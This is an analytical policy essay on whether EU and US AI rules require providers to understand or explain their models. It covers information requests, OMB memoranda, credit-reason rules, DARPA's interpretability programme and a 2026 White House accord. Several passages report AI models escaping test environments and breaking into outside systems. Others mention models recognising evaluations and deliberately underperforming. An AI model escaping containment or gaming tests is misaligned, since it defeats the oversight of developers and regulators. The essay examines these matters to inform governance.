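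The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

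Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also pursued companies that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. None of the questions she described were about why models behave as they do.

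In September the Commission took a harder tone. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

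In October Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients of binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

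The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This is the known question closest to interpretability. It resembles the Code's suggestion that companies tell the AI Office when a chain of thought becomes less legible, though signatories may treat that suggestion as only an example.

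By late November the public record showed information requests but no fines, market restrictions or evaluations under Article 92. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to go further, using evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary.

The Office's powers over unreleased models are also disputed. Several of the models escaped during tests, and Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. The Commission maintains that the systemic-risk duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply before release, because the Act is built around products placed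 on the market. If the Commission is wrong, the Office may be unable to order changes to a model before release, when its developer knows least about it.

### Can a provider comply without understanding its model?

A lab could complete the technical file, publish its data summary, pass its evaluations and answer every question from the AI Office without knowing why its model behaves as it does. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on which danger the rules are meant to prevent.

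The gap matters little to the bank's customer, because her claim to get her €300 back depends on consumer and contract law rather than on anything inside the network. The gap is also tolerable when assessing some much larger dangers. Researchers don't need to know how a model produces its advice to test whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. They can give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute task.

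Tolerance also has a practical justification. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's preamble that finding the best methods for understanding these models is still "an evolving challenge". They also want to credit companies that reach the same level of safety by other means. If the law demanded a true account of a large model's behaviour now, companies would either keep their models out of Europe or, more likely, submit plausible accounts that nobody could check. Whether interpretability methods are reliable enough to base a requirement on is a separate, unsettled question.

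The argument for tolerance is weakest for what the Code calls loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Evaluators who observe only behaviour have to assume that a model acts in tests as it will in use. The Code gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Its list of risk sources includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated, and it requires signatories to guard against models that deliberately underperform. Good test results alone therefore cannot show whether a model is safe or has recognised the tests.

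The AI Office also struggles to check what companies tell it. The open letter objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. With enough staff and access, the Office could repeat a company's tests, but as long as neither the Office nor the company can tell what a model has learned, the Office could not check a claim that the model is safe because it has learned to avoid harm.

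It would therefore be premature to require a particular interpretability method, but companies could already provide more than the present rules ask for, without first solving interpretability. The Code could turn its example about legibility into a commitment, so that a company would have to report when a model's written reasoning becomes harder to follow. It could guarantee outside evaluators access to activations when the risk is loss of control. It could also require each model report to list the important behaviours that the company has observed but cannot explain.

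## What did the 2023 US executive order ask for?

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden asked agencies and companies mainly for tests, reports and notices. The word "interpretability" does not appear in the order, nor in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Biden left explanations largely to independent regulators, the White House budget office and older laws. One of those laws requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, even if an algorithm made the decision. Congress passed it in the 1970s, so it did not depend on the order and remained in force after the order ended.

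### Two forerunners

President Trump had already signed an order on the government's own use of AI, Executive Order 13960, on 3 December 2020. It required agencies to ensure that the operations and outcomes of their AI were "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others, as appropriate" (Federal Register, 2020). A separate principle on transparency covered disclosure to Congress and the public.

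"Sufficiently" is as vague here as it is in Article 13 of the AI Act, and "as appropriate" weakens the duty further. An agency could argue that its own specialists understood a system and that nobody else needed to. The order did require each agency to list its AI uses every year and, within 120 days of finishing the list, to plan how to fix or retire any that broke the principles. But it did not cover defence, intelligence, research or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. It also created no right enforceable in court, so a person who lost a benefit because of an incomprehensible system could not sue under it.

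The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) focused instead on the people whom automated systems affect. After a year of public consultation, it set out five protections for the American public, including "notice and explanation". According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), people should know that an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them. Under this principle, the people affected would need to understand the system's role, not just the agency's engineers.

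The Blueprint was not binding either. Winters (2022), a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, quotes its disclaimer that it creates no legal right. His article, *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, treats the Blueprint as a set of instructions that others could put into force. A year later, Biden had the chance to do that for federal agencies.

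### What the order contains

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) does not use the words "interpretable" or "interpretability" anywhere in its 39 pages. "Explain" appears once, in section 8(a). "Transparent" or "transparency" appears four times: in that same section, in the definition of a testbed for new technology, in a passage on how employers use workers' data, and in an instruction about listing the government's own AI uses.

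In section 2 of the order, Biden recognised the problem of "AI's opacity and complexity", the same two words EU legislators used in recital 72 of the AI Act. The EU responded by requiring high-risk systems that deployers can understand, while Biden called for testing before release and monitoring afterwards. His approach is close to the view that regulators should judge AI by its results.

### Section 8(a) and the ability to explain

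In section 8(a), Biden encouraged independent regulators to consider using their full powers to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and other risks of AI. This could include clarifying their expectations for the transparency of AI models and for "regulated entities' ability to explain their use of AI models".

The order only "encouraged" independent regulators, "as they deem appropriate", "to consider" this. Its definition of an agency excludes these regulators, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the president, so Biden did not give them direct instructions here. Section 8(a) could lead to new requirements for a bank only if its regulator chose to act under an existing law.

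The passage also covers less than it seems to, because explaining how a model is used is easier than explaining its outputs. A bank could truthfully tell its regulator that it uses a neural network to rank loan applications, tests the network every quarter and has a loan officer review borderline cases. This would explain its use of the model, even if the bank didn't know why any particular applicant got a low score.

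### Public benefits under section 7.2

Section 7.2 dealt with systems like those in the Dutch benefits scandal. State and local governments run many American benefit programmes that receive federal money. Biden gave two cabinet secretaries 180 days to address how these governments used automated systems.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan to promote telling recipients about such systems, checking regularly for unjust denials, and allowing appeals to human reviewers. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department oversees food assistance, had to issue guidance on similar points. The guidance also had to help ensure that programmes could audit "the logic used to arrive at an individual decision" and correct it if necessary, so that reviewers could evaluate appeals.

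This is the closest the order comes to asking for interpretability. Suppose a state's software cut a family's food assistance because it counted one wage twice. A reviewer who could trace the calculation would find the mistake, but one who saw only the final amount might confirm it. If the software had been a large neural network, the state might have had to replace it to follow the guidance.

But the audit was for the people handling the appeal, and section 7.2 did not entitle the family to see the result. Biden also asked for guidance to the states rather than a binding regulation.

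### What section 4.2 required of AI developers

Biden used stronger powers over the largest models, under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents authority over private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons.

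Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, a model with one trillion parameters crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about twelve days.

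Developers had to report their training activities and how they protected them, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them, and how the model performed in red-team tests. In these tests, people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Developers also had to describe what they had done to make the model safer. NIST was to write guidance on the testing. Until it did, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

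A company might report that specialists had asked its model 500 questions about dangerous viruses and received useful help on four. Officials would learn how often the safeguards failed under those conditions but not why, and the order did not require the company to find out.

As with the EU's evaluation duties, such results are more useful for judging whether a model could help with biological weapons than whether it could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", another danger in the order's definition of these models. The interim list did not mention deception, and companies did not have to give officials access to a model's internals.

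*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to government. All the provisions discussed here except section 4.2 fit that description.

| Section | Who had to act | Did it bind companies? | What it could bring to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | Commerce Department | Yes, once the department required reports | Training activities, security and test results |
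| 6(b) | Labor Department | No, it led to best practices for employers | How employers use AI and workers' data |
| 7.2(b) | Health and Agriculture departments | No | Use of automated systems in benefits, and the logic of some decisions |
| 8(a) | Independent regulators, if they wished | Only if a regulator acted under existing law | How companies use AI models |
| 10.1(b) | White House budget office | No | Federal agencies' use of AI |

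Biden had far more freedom to direct the federal government's own decisions than those of private companies. In section 10.1(b), he told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to draw on the Blueprint in setting minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. His list of practices includes notice that AI is in use and human consideration of adverse decisions, but it leaves out explanation, which the Blueprint had paired with notice.

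### How memorandum M-24-10 put the order into practice

OMB carried out this instruction in March 2024 with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10. The memorandum covers "rights-impacting" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person or organisation. OMB presumed that a long list of uses met this definition, including screening job applicants, assessing asylum seekers, predicting reoffending and deciding who gets government benefits.

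Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the AI. They had to assess its likely benefits and risks, test it under realistic conditions and look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Someone at the agency who had not helped develop the system had to review the results. If a vendor would not share its source code or model, the agency could test the system by sending it queries and studying the answers, so it could comply even if none of its staff understood the model.

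Suppose a federal agency used such a model to help decide disability claims and denied one. Under M-24-10, the claimant should have been able to find a plain-language description of the system in the agency's public list of AI uses. The agency should also have told her, within a reasonable time, that the service relied on AI.

After the refusal, the agency had to notify her that its use of AI had led to an adverse decision. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. Where practicable, a person had to consider her objection, and the agency had to give her a convenient way to choose a human alternative to the AI. Agencies did not have to offer that choice for systems used solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes.

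The notice did not have to contain reasons. On explanations, M-24-10 requires only that agencies "abide by any existing obligations", so she would be entitled to reasons only if the law governing her benefit already required them. Otherwise she could appeal, but without knowing what to argue against, much like the teachers in Houston. The right to human consideration partly makes up for this, because a reviewer who examined the whole claim afresh might still catch the mistake. It would help much less if the reviewer mainly looked at the model's score.

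In its November 2023 draft, OMB (2023) "strongly encouraged" agencies to explain such decisions, but it dropped this from the final version. The draft would also have required agencies, where practicable, to notify people whenever AI meaningfully influenced a decision about them. The final version requires notice only for adverse decisions, but it removes the "where practicable" qualification.

OMB explained some of its choices in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments. Some commenters asked for stricter and more detailed notices, while others thought the draft was too burdensome. OMB answered that a single standard would be impractical because government decisions vary so much. It also rejected a proposal that agencies publish their systems' source code and training data with a plain-language analysis, because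 other laws and policies limit what agencies may release.

### Are exact explanations feasible?

OMB concedes in a footnote to M-24-10 that exact explanations of AI decisions "may not be technically feasible". The draft made the stronger claim that they are "often not technically feasible".

The weaker wording is more accurate. The memorandum's definition of AI sets no minimum complexity, so it includes models as readable as a logistic regression. An agency's choice of model therefore partly determines whether an exact explanation is possible, and the memorandum does not require agencies to prefer a readable model.

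When agencies cannot explain a decision exactly, they should still describe its general nature, including the data behind it, the design of the AI and the wider process in which staff used it. The disability claimant might learn that the model compared her medical records and work history with past claims, and that an official made the final decision. This would help her understand the procedure, but she would not know whether a missing scan or a part-time job had counted against her.

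OMB also wanted explanations to be "technologically valid", and more comprehensive for riskier decisions. An agency that followed this advice would give the claimant a list of reasons only if it had grounds to believe they were the real ones. The footnote is sensible advice for agencies that already owe someone an explanation, but it does not create a duty to give one.

M-24-10 also required training so that staff could interpret the AI's output and resist automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act will require of high-risk systems. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations, but the agency had to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as the law allowed. OMB could also give agencies an extra year to comply, and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the practices.

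Mondaq's *The Impact of New Requirements and Guidance for AI Governance* (2024) notes that the memorandum had no legal effect on the private sector, though it might indicate what would come later. Private employers and lenders therefore did not have to follow it, but companies that sold AI to the government could expect requests for documentation and test results.

### Credit refusals, where a statute requires reasons

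An American whose bank refuses her a loan has a stronger right than the disability claimant had under M-24-10. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender must give specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify her, and she can sue if it neither includes the reasons in that notice nor tells her that she may request them.

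Regulation B also bars a lender from saying only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of the passing score. A lender who told an applicant only that she got 41 and needed 60, as the European employer did, would not satisfy this rule. The lender must also give the reasons that actually affected its decision.

Lenders have long produced these reasons from scorecards, which award points for each fact about an applicant. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

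shortfall = average points for the factor − applicant's points for the factor

The factors with the largest shortfalls become the principal reasons. The lender can take the average either from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. In this invented example, the choice matters:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
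| Missed payments | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| Income | 35 | 37 | 36 |

Her largest shortfall is 25 points for missed payments when she is compared with applicants who just passed, but 18 points for time at her address when she is compared with all applicants. So even with a completely readable model, the main reason depends partly on the comparison. A lender can largely avoid this problem by naming both factors.

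According to the commentary, a lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that two years was too short. The applicant then knows where to look for a mistake, but not what would have changed the result. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU Court of Justice suggested that telling applicants what would have changed the result might be a sufficient explanation.

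A neural network has no column of points to subtract, so a lender that uses one usually needs a post-hoc method to estimate which factors mattered. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that it is no defence that the technology is opaque. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

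The Bureau's second circular, issued in September 2023, addressed vague reasons for credit decisions. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common grounds for refusal, and some lenders ticked the nearest box. The Bureau warned that this was not enough if the box did not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cuts somebody's credit limit because of where she shops should not just write "purchasing history". It may need to name the type of business or goods that counted against her.

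The Bureau reached a stricter conclusion than OMB. OMB accepted that an agency might be unable to explain a decision exactly and asked it to describe the decision in general terms. Under the Bureau's reading, a lender that cannot identify the true principal reasons has to use a different model. The conclusions differ because Congress had required lenders to give reasons, with no exception for complicated technology, while agencies had no comparable general duty under M-24-10. Even so, a lender has to identify only the main factors and does not have to understand every computation in the model.

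Both circulars came out before Biden signed his order, and they interpret the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B without creating separate duties. If they were withdrawn, lenders and applicants would lose an official interpretation, but lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Biden's order did not address credit refusal notices. It mentions the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only in connection with advertising on digital platforms, where it encouraged but did not require the Bureau to issue guidance.

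### The revocation on 20 January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The Commerce Department no longer had a presidential instruction to collect reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, cabinet departments no longer had to finish outstanding guidance, and the encouragement in section 8(a) no longer applied.

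The revocation did not cancel everything agencies had already done under the order. A few days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order (section 5; Federal Register, 2025). The review would have been unnecessary if those actions had all lapsed automatically.

M-24-10 was one of the documents that remained after Biden's order was revoked. During the consultation, one commenter had doubted whether OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using non-compliant AI. OMB replied that the memorandum also rested on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. The memorandum therefore still had a legal basis without the order. The statutes required OMB to issue guidance on AI but left it free to change its content.

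The revocation did not change statutes or constitutional rights. Lenders still had to explain why they refused credit, and government employees could still argue, as Houston's teachers had, that due process entitled them to check a secret score. The Defense Production Act also remained, so a later president could try to use it to require reports from AI developers again. Trump's 2020 order, which included the principle that government AI should be understandable, stayed in place too.

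The disability claimant was in a weaker position because her notice and access to a human reviewer came from M-24-10, unless another law provided them, and OMB could withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress. In March 2025 the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation, and its allies urged OMB to keep the plain-language descriptions of AI systems and the notices to people harmed by a decision. On 3 April, about four months after the minimum practices became compulsory, OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21 (AGORA, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025).

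## What has US executive action asked for since the order was revoked?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's order. The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and calls for AI systems free from ideological bias. It does not mention explanations or people affected by automated decisions. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and OMB 60 days to revise the Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

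OMB then dropped most of the requirements to tell people about the AI used in a decision. A few months later, the action plan treated interpretability as a research problem, mainly because the armed forces could not rely on systems that nobody understood.

### Which duties to affected people survived

On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. In the new text, OMB merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact" AI. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide claims to critical federal benefits is high-impact, so the memorandum should still cover the disability claimant. But it gives her less:

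| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of AI uses | Yes, with plain-language descriptions | Yes, at least once a year, with contents that OMB sets separately |
| Tell people that a service relies on AI | Yes | No, except in some pilot programmes |
| Tell someone that AI led to an adverse decision | Yes | No |
| Give reasons for the decision | Only if another law requires it | Only if another law requires it |
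| Have a person review the decision | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Provide for appeals | Tell the person about any right to appeal | Offer a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Let people choose a human instead of the AI | Yes, with exceptions | No, except in some pilot programmes |

The claimant can still appeal the refusal, but her appeal is weaker because the refusal letter no longer has to mention AI. If she doesn't know that a model scored her claim, she has no reason to ask whether it misread her medical records. She might find the model in the agency's public list, but the list wouldn't show whether officials had used it on her claim.

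The ACLU had asked OMB to keep both the public lists and the notices of adverse decisions, but OMB kept only the lists. It now asks for notice only in pilots, where agencies should, when possible, let people opt in or out and give them enough information to choose. These pilots are exempt from the other minimum practices, so a participant might get notice but no human review.

Neither M-25-21 nor M-24-10, the memo it replaced, requires explanations, but M-25-21 adds a preference for more explainable models. It gave agencies 270 days to update their internal policies, which "should aim to advance" the use of models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". The wording is weak, but an agency that followed it might choose a logistic regression over a neural network for disability claims. Its staff could then trace a score to its causes, though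 they would not have to tell the claimant what they found.

Some agencies already use models this simple. Friedler and Selbst give the example of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses a set of logistic regressions to estimate its patients' health risks. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the old and new memoranda and finds the continuity more striking than the differences. Under both, agencies must follow minimum practices or stop using the AI. The biggest changes it identifies are a more explicit focus on managing risk and a lower priority for bias and equity.

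Friedler helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and contributed to M-24-10, so she is partly judging how much of her own work survived. Her judgment is accurate for the duties that agencies carry out internally. They still have to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, have someone outside the development team review that assessment, and train staff to interpret the output. Her judgment is much less accurate for what agencies owe the claimant directly. The new memorandum also gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, although the earlier deadline had passed in December 2024.

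A companion memorandum, M-25-22, replaced the Biden administration's guidance on buying AI. It directs agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at reasonable cost, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It also requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact uses, as quoted by Friedler and Selbst. A company that sells the disability model may therefore have to help the agency test it. If the company withholds the model and its data, the agency can test the model from outside by submitting sample claims, as it could under M-24-10.

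### Interpretability in the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan's summary page lists 15 headings under its first pillar, innovation, and one of them is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs."

The item says that the inner workings of frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, are poorly understood (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Engineers know in general how large language models work, but they often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The plan argues that this makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use "in defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

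They recommend three actions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, should lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. It should work with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. The government's next research strategy, the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, should prioritise the same subjects. Several departments, including Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, should organise AI hackathons for outside experts.

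The European Commission gives almost the same premise for the AI Act, but it worries that a rejected job applicant cannot find out whether the decision was fair, while the Action Plan addresses the problem that a commander cannot rely on the system. Interpretability research could help with both problems, but success in the American programme would probably lead to more use of AI in dangerous settings, and the Action Plan item gives no one a right to an explanation.

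The inference from "we cannot explain it" to "we cannot predict it" is also weaker than it looks, because people with enough experience can predict what they cannot explain, as doctors did with aspirin. The inference is stronger in war, where an enemy deliberately creates situations that are new to the system and the developer cannot test for all of them.

Reactions to the item were mostly favourable, though some commentators wanted more. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed it and wanted the programme to include subjects that companies neglect, such as how several AI agents interact. A commentary in Insurance Journal criticised the plan for leaving out how much worse the problem would become with systems more capable than today's. The Federation of American Scientists had argued that the government should give priority to interpretable AI when it buys systems for high-stakes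 uses. That would affect products much sooner than a research programme, but the closest existing instruction, in M-25-21, applies only "where possible".

### What DARPA has launched

The programme now exists as AI Forge. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide from June, invites university teams to propose short research projects and offers them access to computing power and models on the scale that leading companies use. DARPA, NSF and CAISI drew up the research questions after a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. They plan to update them every six months.

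DARPA defines interpretability broadly, as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. It sets five challenges under this heading:

- **Causes.** Find which internal mechanisms produce a decision and predict how they will behave under stress.
- **Long failures.** Trace a failure that develops over many steps, without access to the model's internals.
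- **Scale.** Generate explanations automatically for different users, and keep checking that they are true.
- **Agents.** Reconstruct why a system that plans and uses tools took a particular series of actions.
- **Scientific discovery.** Evaluate research by AI systems that know more than the human experts checking it.

The first challenge addresses a limit of many current methods, which show only that some feature of the input mattered. If a model labels a lorry in a satellite photograph as a missile launcher, a correlational method might highlight the lorry's long shadow. To show that the shadow caused the mistake, a researcher would have to find the part of the network that responds to shadows, change it, and see whether the label changed too. If it did, the researcher could predict more such mistakes in the evening, when shadows are longer, and warn analysts.

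On the third challenge, DARPA warns that simply automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much.

DARPA wants to equip operators, auditors and researchers. It says it funds this work because military needs offer no immediate commercial return, so companies underfund them. That may be true of fast-moving battlefield systems, but it is less obviously true of interpretability as a whole, since AI companies also want to know why their agents misbehave.

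By June 2026, nearly a year after the plan came out, AI Forge had got as far as inviting proposals. This is typical of the plan's progress. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence on 27 August 2026 and counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33. Most of the evidence was of administrative steps, such as guidance, solicitations and task forces, and there was much less evidence of results.

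Critics also point out that the president's 2026 budget request would have cut the NSF's funding by more than half, though Congress did not accept a cut of that size. The administration can't easily ask universities for breakthroughs while proposing to remove much of their research money. This objection applies less to AI Forge itself, because DARPA leads the programme and has its own budget, but it becomes stronger over a longer period because NSF grants pay to train many of the people who would later apply to DARPA.

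### What vendors must disclose about "unbiased" AI

In the same month as the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

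OMB implemented the order on 11 December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must request four things from every language model vendor: its acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report outputs that break the principles. The cards usually summarise the training process, known risks and test scores.

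An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for further details:

- how training affected the factual accuracy of the outputs
- the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions a model receives before the user's question
- what kinds of output the vendor's filters block
- the results of tests for bias, such as pairs of matching questions on political topics
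- any changes the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules

A vendor that had altered its model to comply with the EU's AI Act might therefore have to tell an American agency.

None of these items requires a vendor to explain why its model gave a particular answer, share the model's chain of thought or identify the internal components responsible. The system prompt comes closest to explaining an answer. Suppose an official asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence on a minimum wage increase and gets a one-sided answer. An instruction in the prompt to rely on a certain group of economists would be a likely cause, but the prompt would not show a slant that came from the training data.

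Agencies can also ask about features that make a model cite its sources. A citation helps officials check whether a statement is true, but the model may cite a report it didn't use.

OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets, and few agencies could interpret the weights anyway. But the agency must then rely on the vendor's own account, and Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The agency could run its own paired questions, and would probably learn more about bias from them than from the weights. Training records and internal messages would be better evidence of whether a developer encoded a bias intentionally than any study of the network.

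Hickok also argues that existing contracts get too little scrutiny. Agencies must include the new terms in new contracts, but have to add them to existing ones only "to the extent practicable". The memorandum does not apply to national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

By mid-2026 the administration had become more worried about AI models that could find and exploit flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association counts the order among the signs of a more cautious stance, after companies had enjoyed a relatively free hand (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026).

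The order gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified set of benchmarks for measuring how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Because this test measures capability directly, it could catch a small but dangerous model that falls below the threshold in the EU's test for systemic risk, which starts from the amount of computation used in training.

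The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that defend critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

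The order does not mention interpretability, explanation or the reasoning of models. A benchmark of this kind might give a model 200 vulnerable programs and count how many it breaks into. This would measure what the model can do, which is sensible when the fear is that criminals will use it. To judge whether the model might attack a system without being asked, officials would also need to know about its tendencies.

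The order does not specify what kind of access the government gets. Specialists would need the weights and activations, not just a chat interface, to study the model's internals during the 30 days. The framework remained confidential after the deadline, so people outside the government could not find out which kind of access it gets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others wrote to Trump on 9 September to ask for the framework's release, arguing that it "must be public".

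Classifying the benchmarks is reasonable because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them and escape review. That risk does not justify classifying the procedure, such as who may examine a model and what happens to the findings.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further and argues that the review works as a licensing system without authority from Congress. The order expressly states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may still find it hard to refuse. The Wilson Center reports that in June the administration used a temporary export control to limit foreign access to an Anthropic model, after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. That example might make developers doubt that the review is entirely optional.

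### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short agreement at the White House. The same day, Trump signed an order telling agencies to use "super intelligence", which he had just adopted as the official term for AI.

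The text, most of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
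3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord does not mention interpretability. The first layer could involve it, because a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) is difficult to judge from behaviour alone. But the companies can choose their own methods, and most of the text concerns whether controls work, not whether anyone understands the model. An auditor could confirm that an alarm goes off whenever a model tries to leave its test environment, and the company could fix the gap the model used, without anyone knowing why the model tried to leave.

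The third layer is still useful. The government often relies on what companies report about themselves, as M-26-04 illustrates, and an outside evaluator with good access might catch a false or careless report. How useful the layer is will depend on who picks the evaluator and what the evaluator may see, and the accord lets the company decide both.

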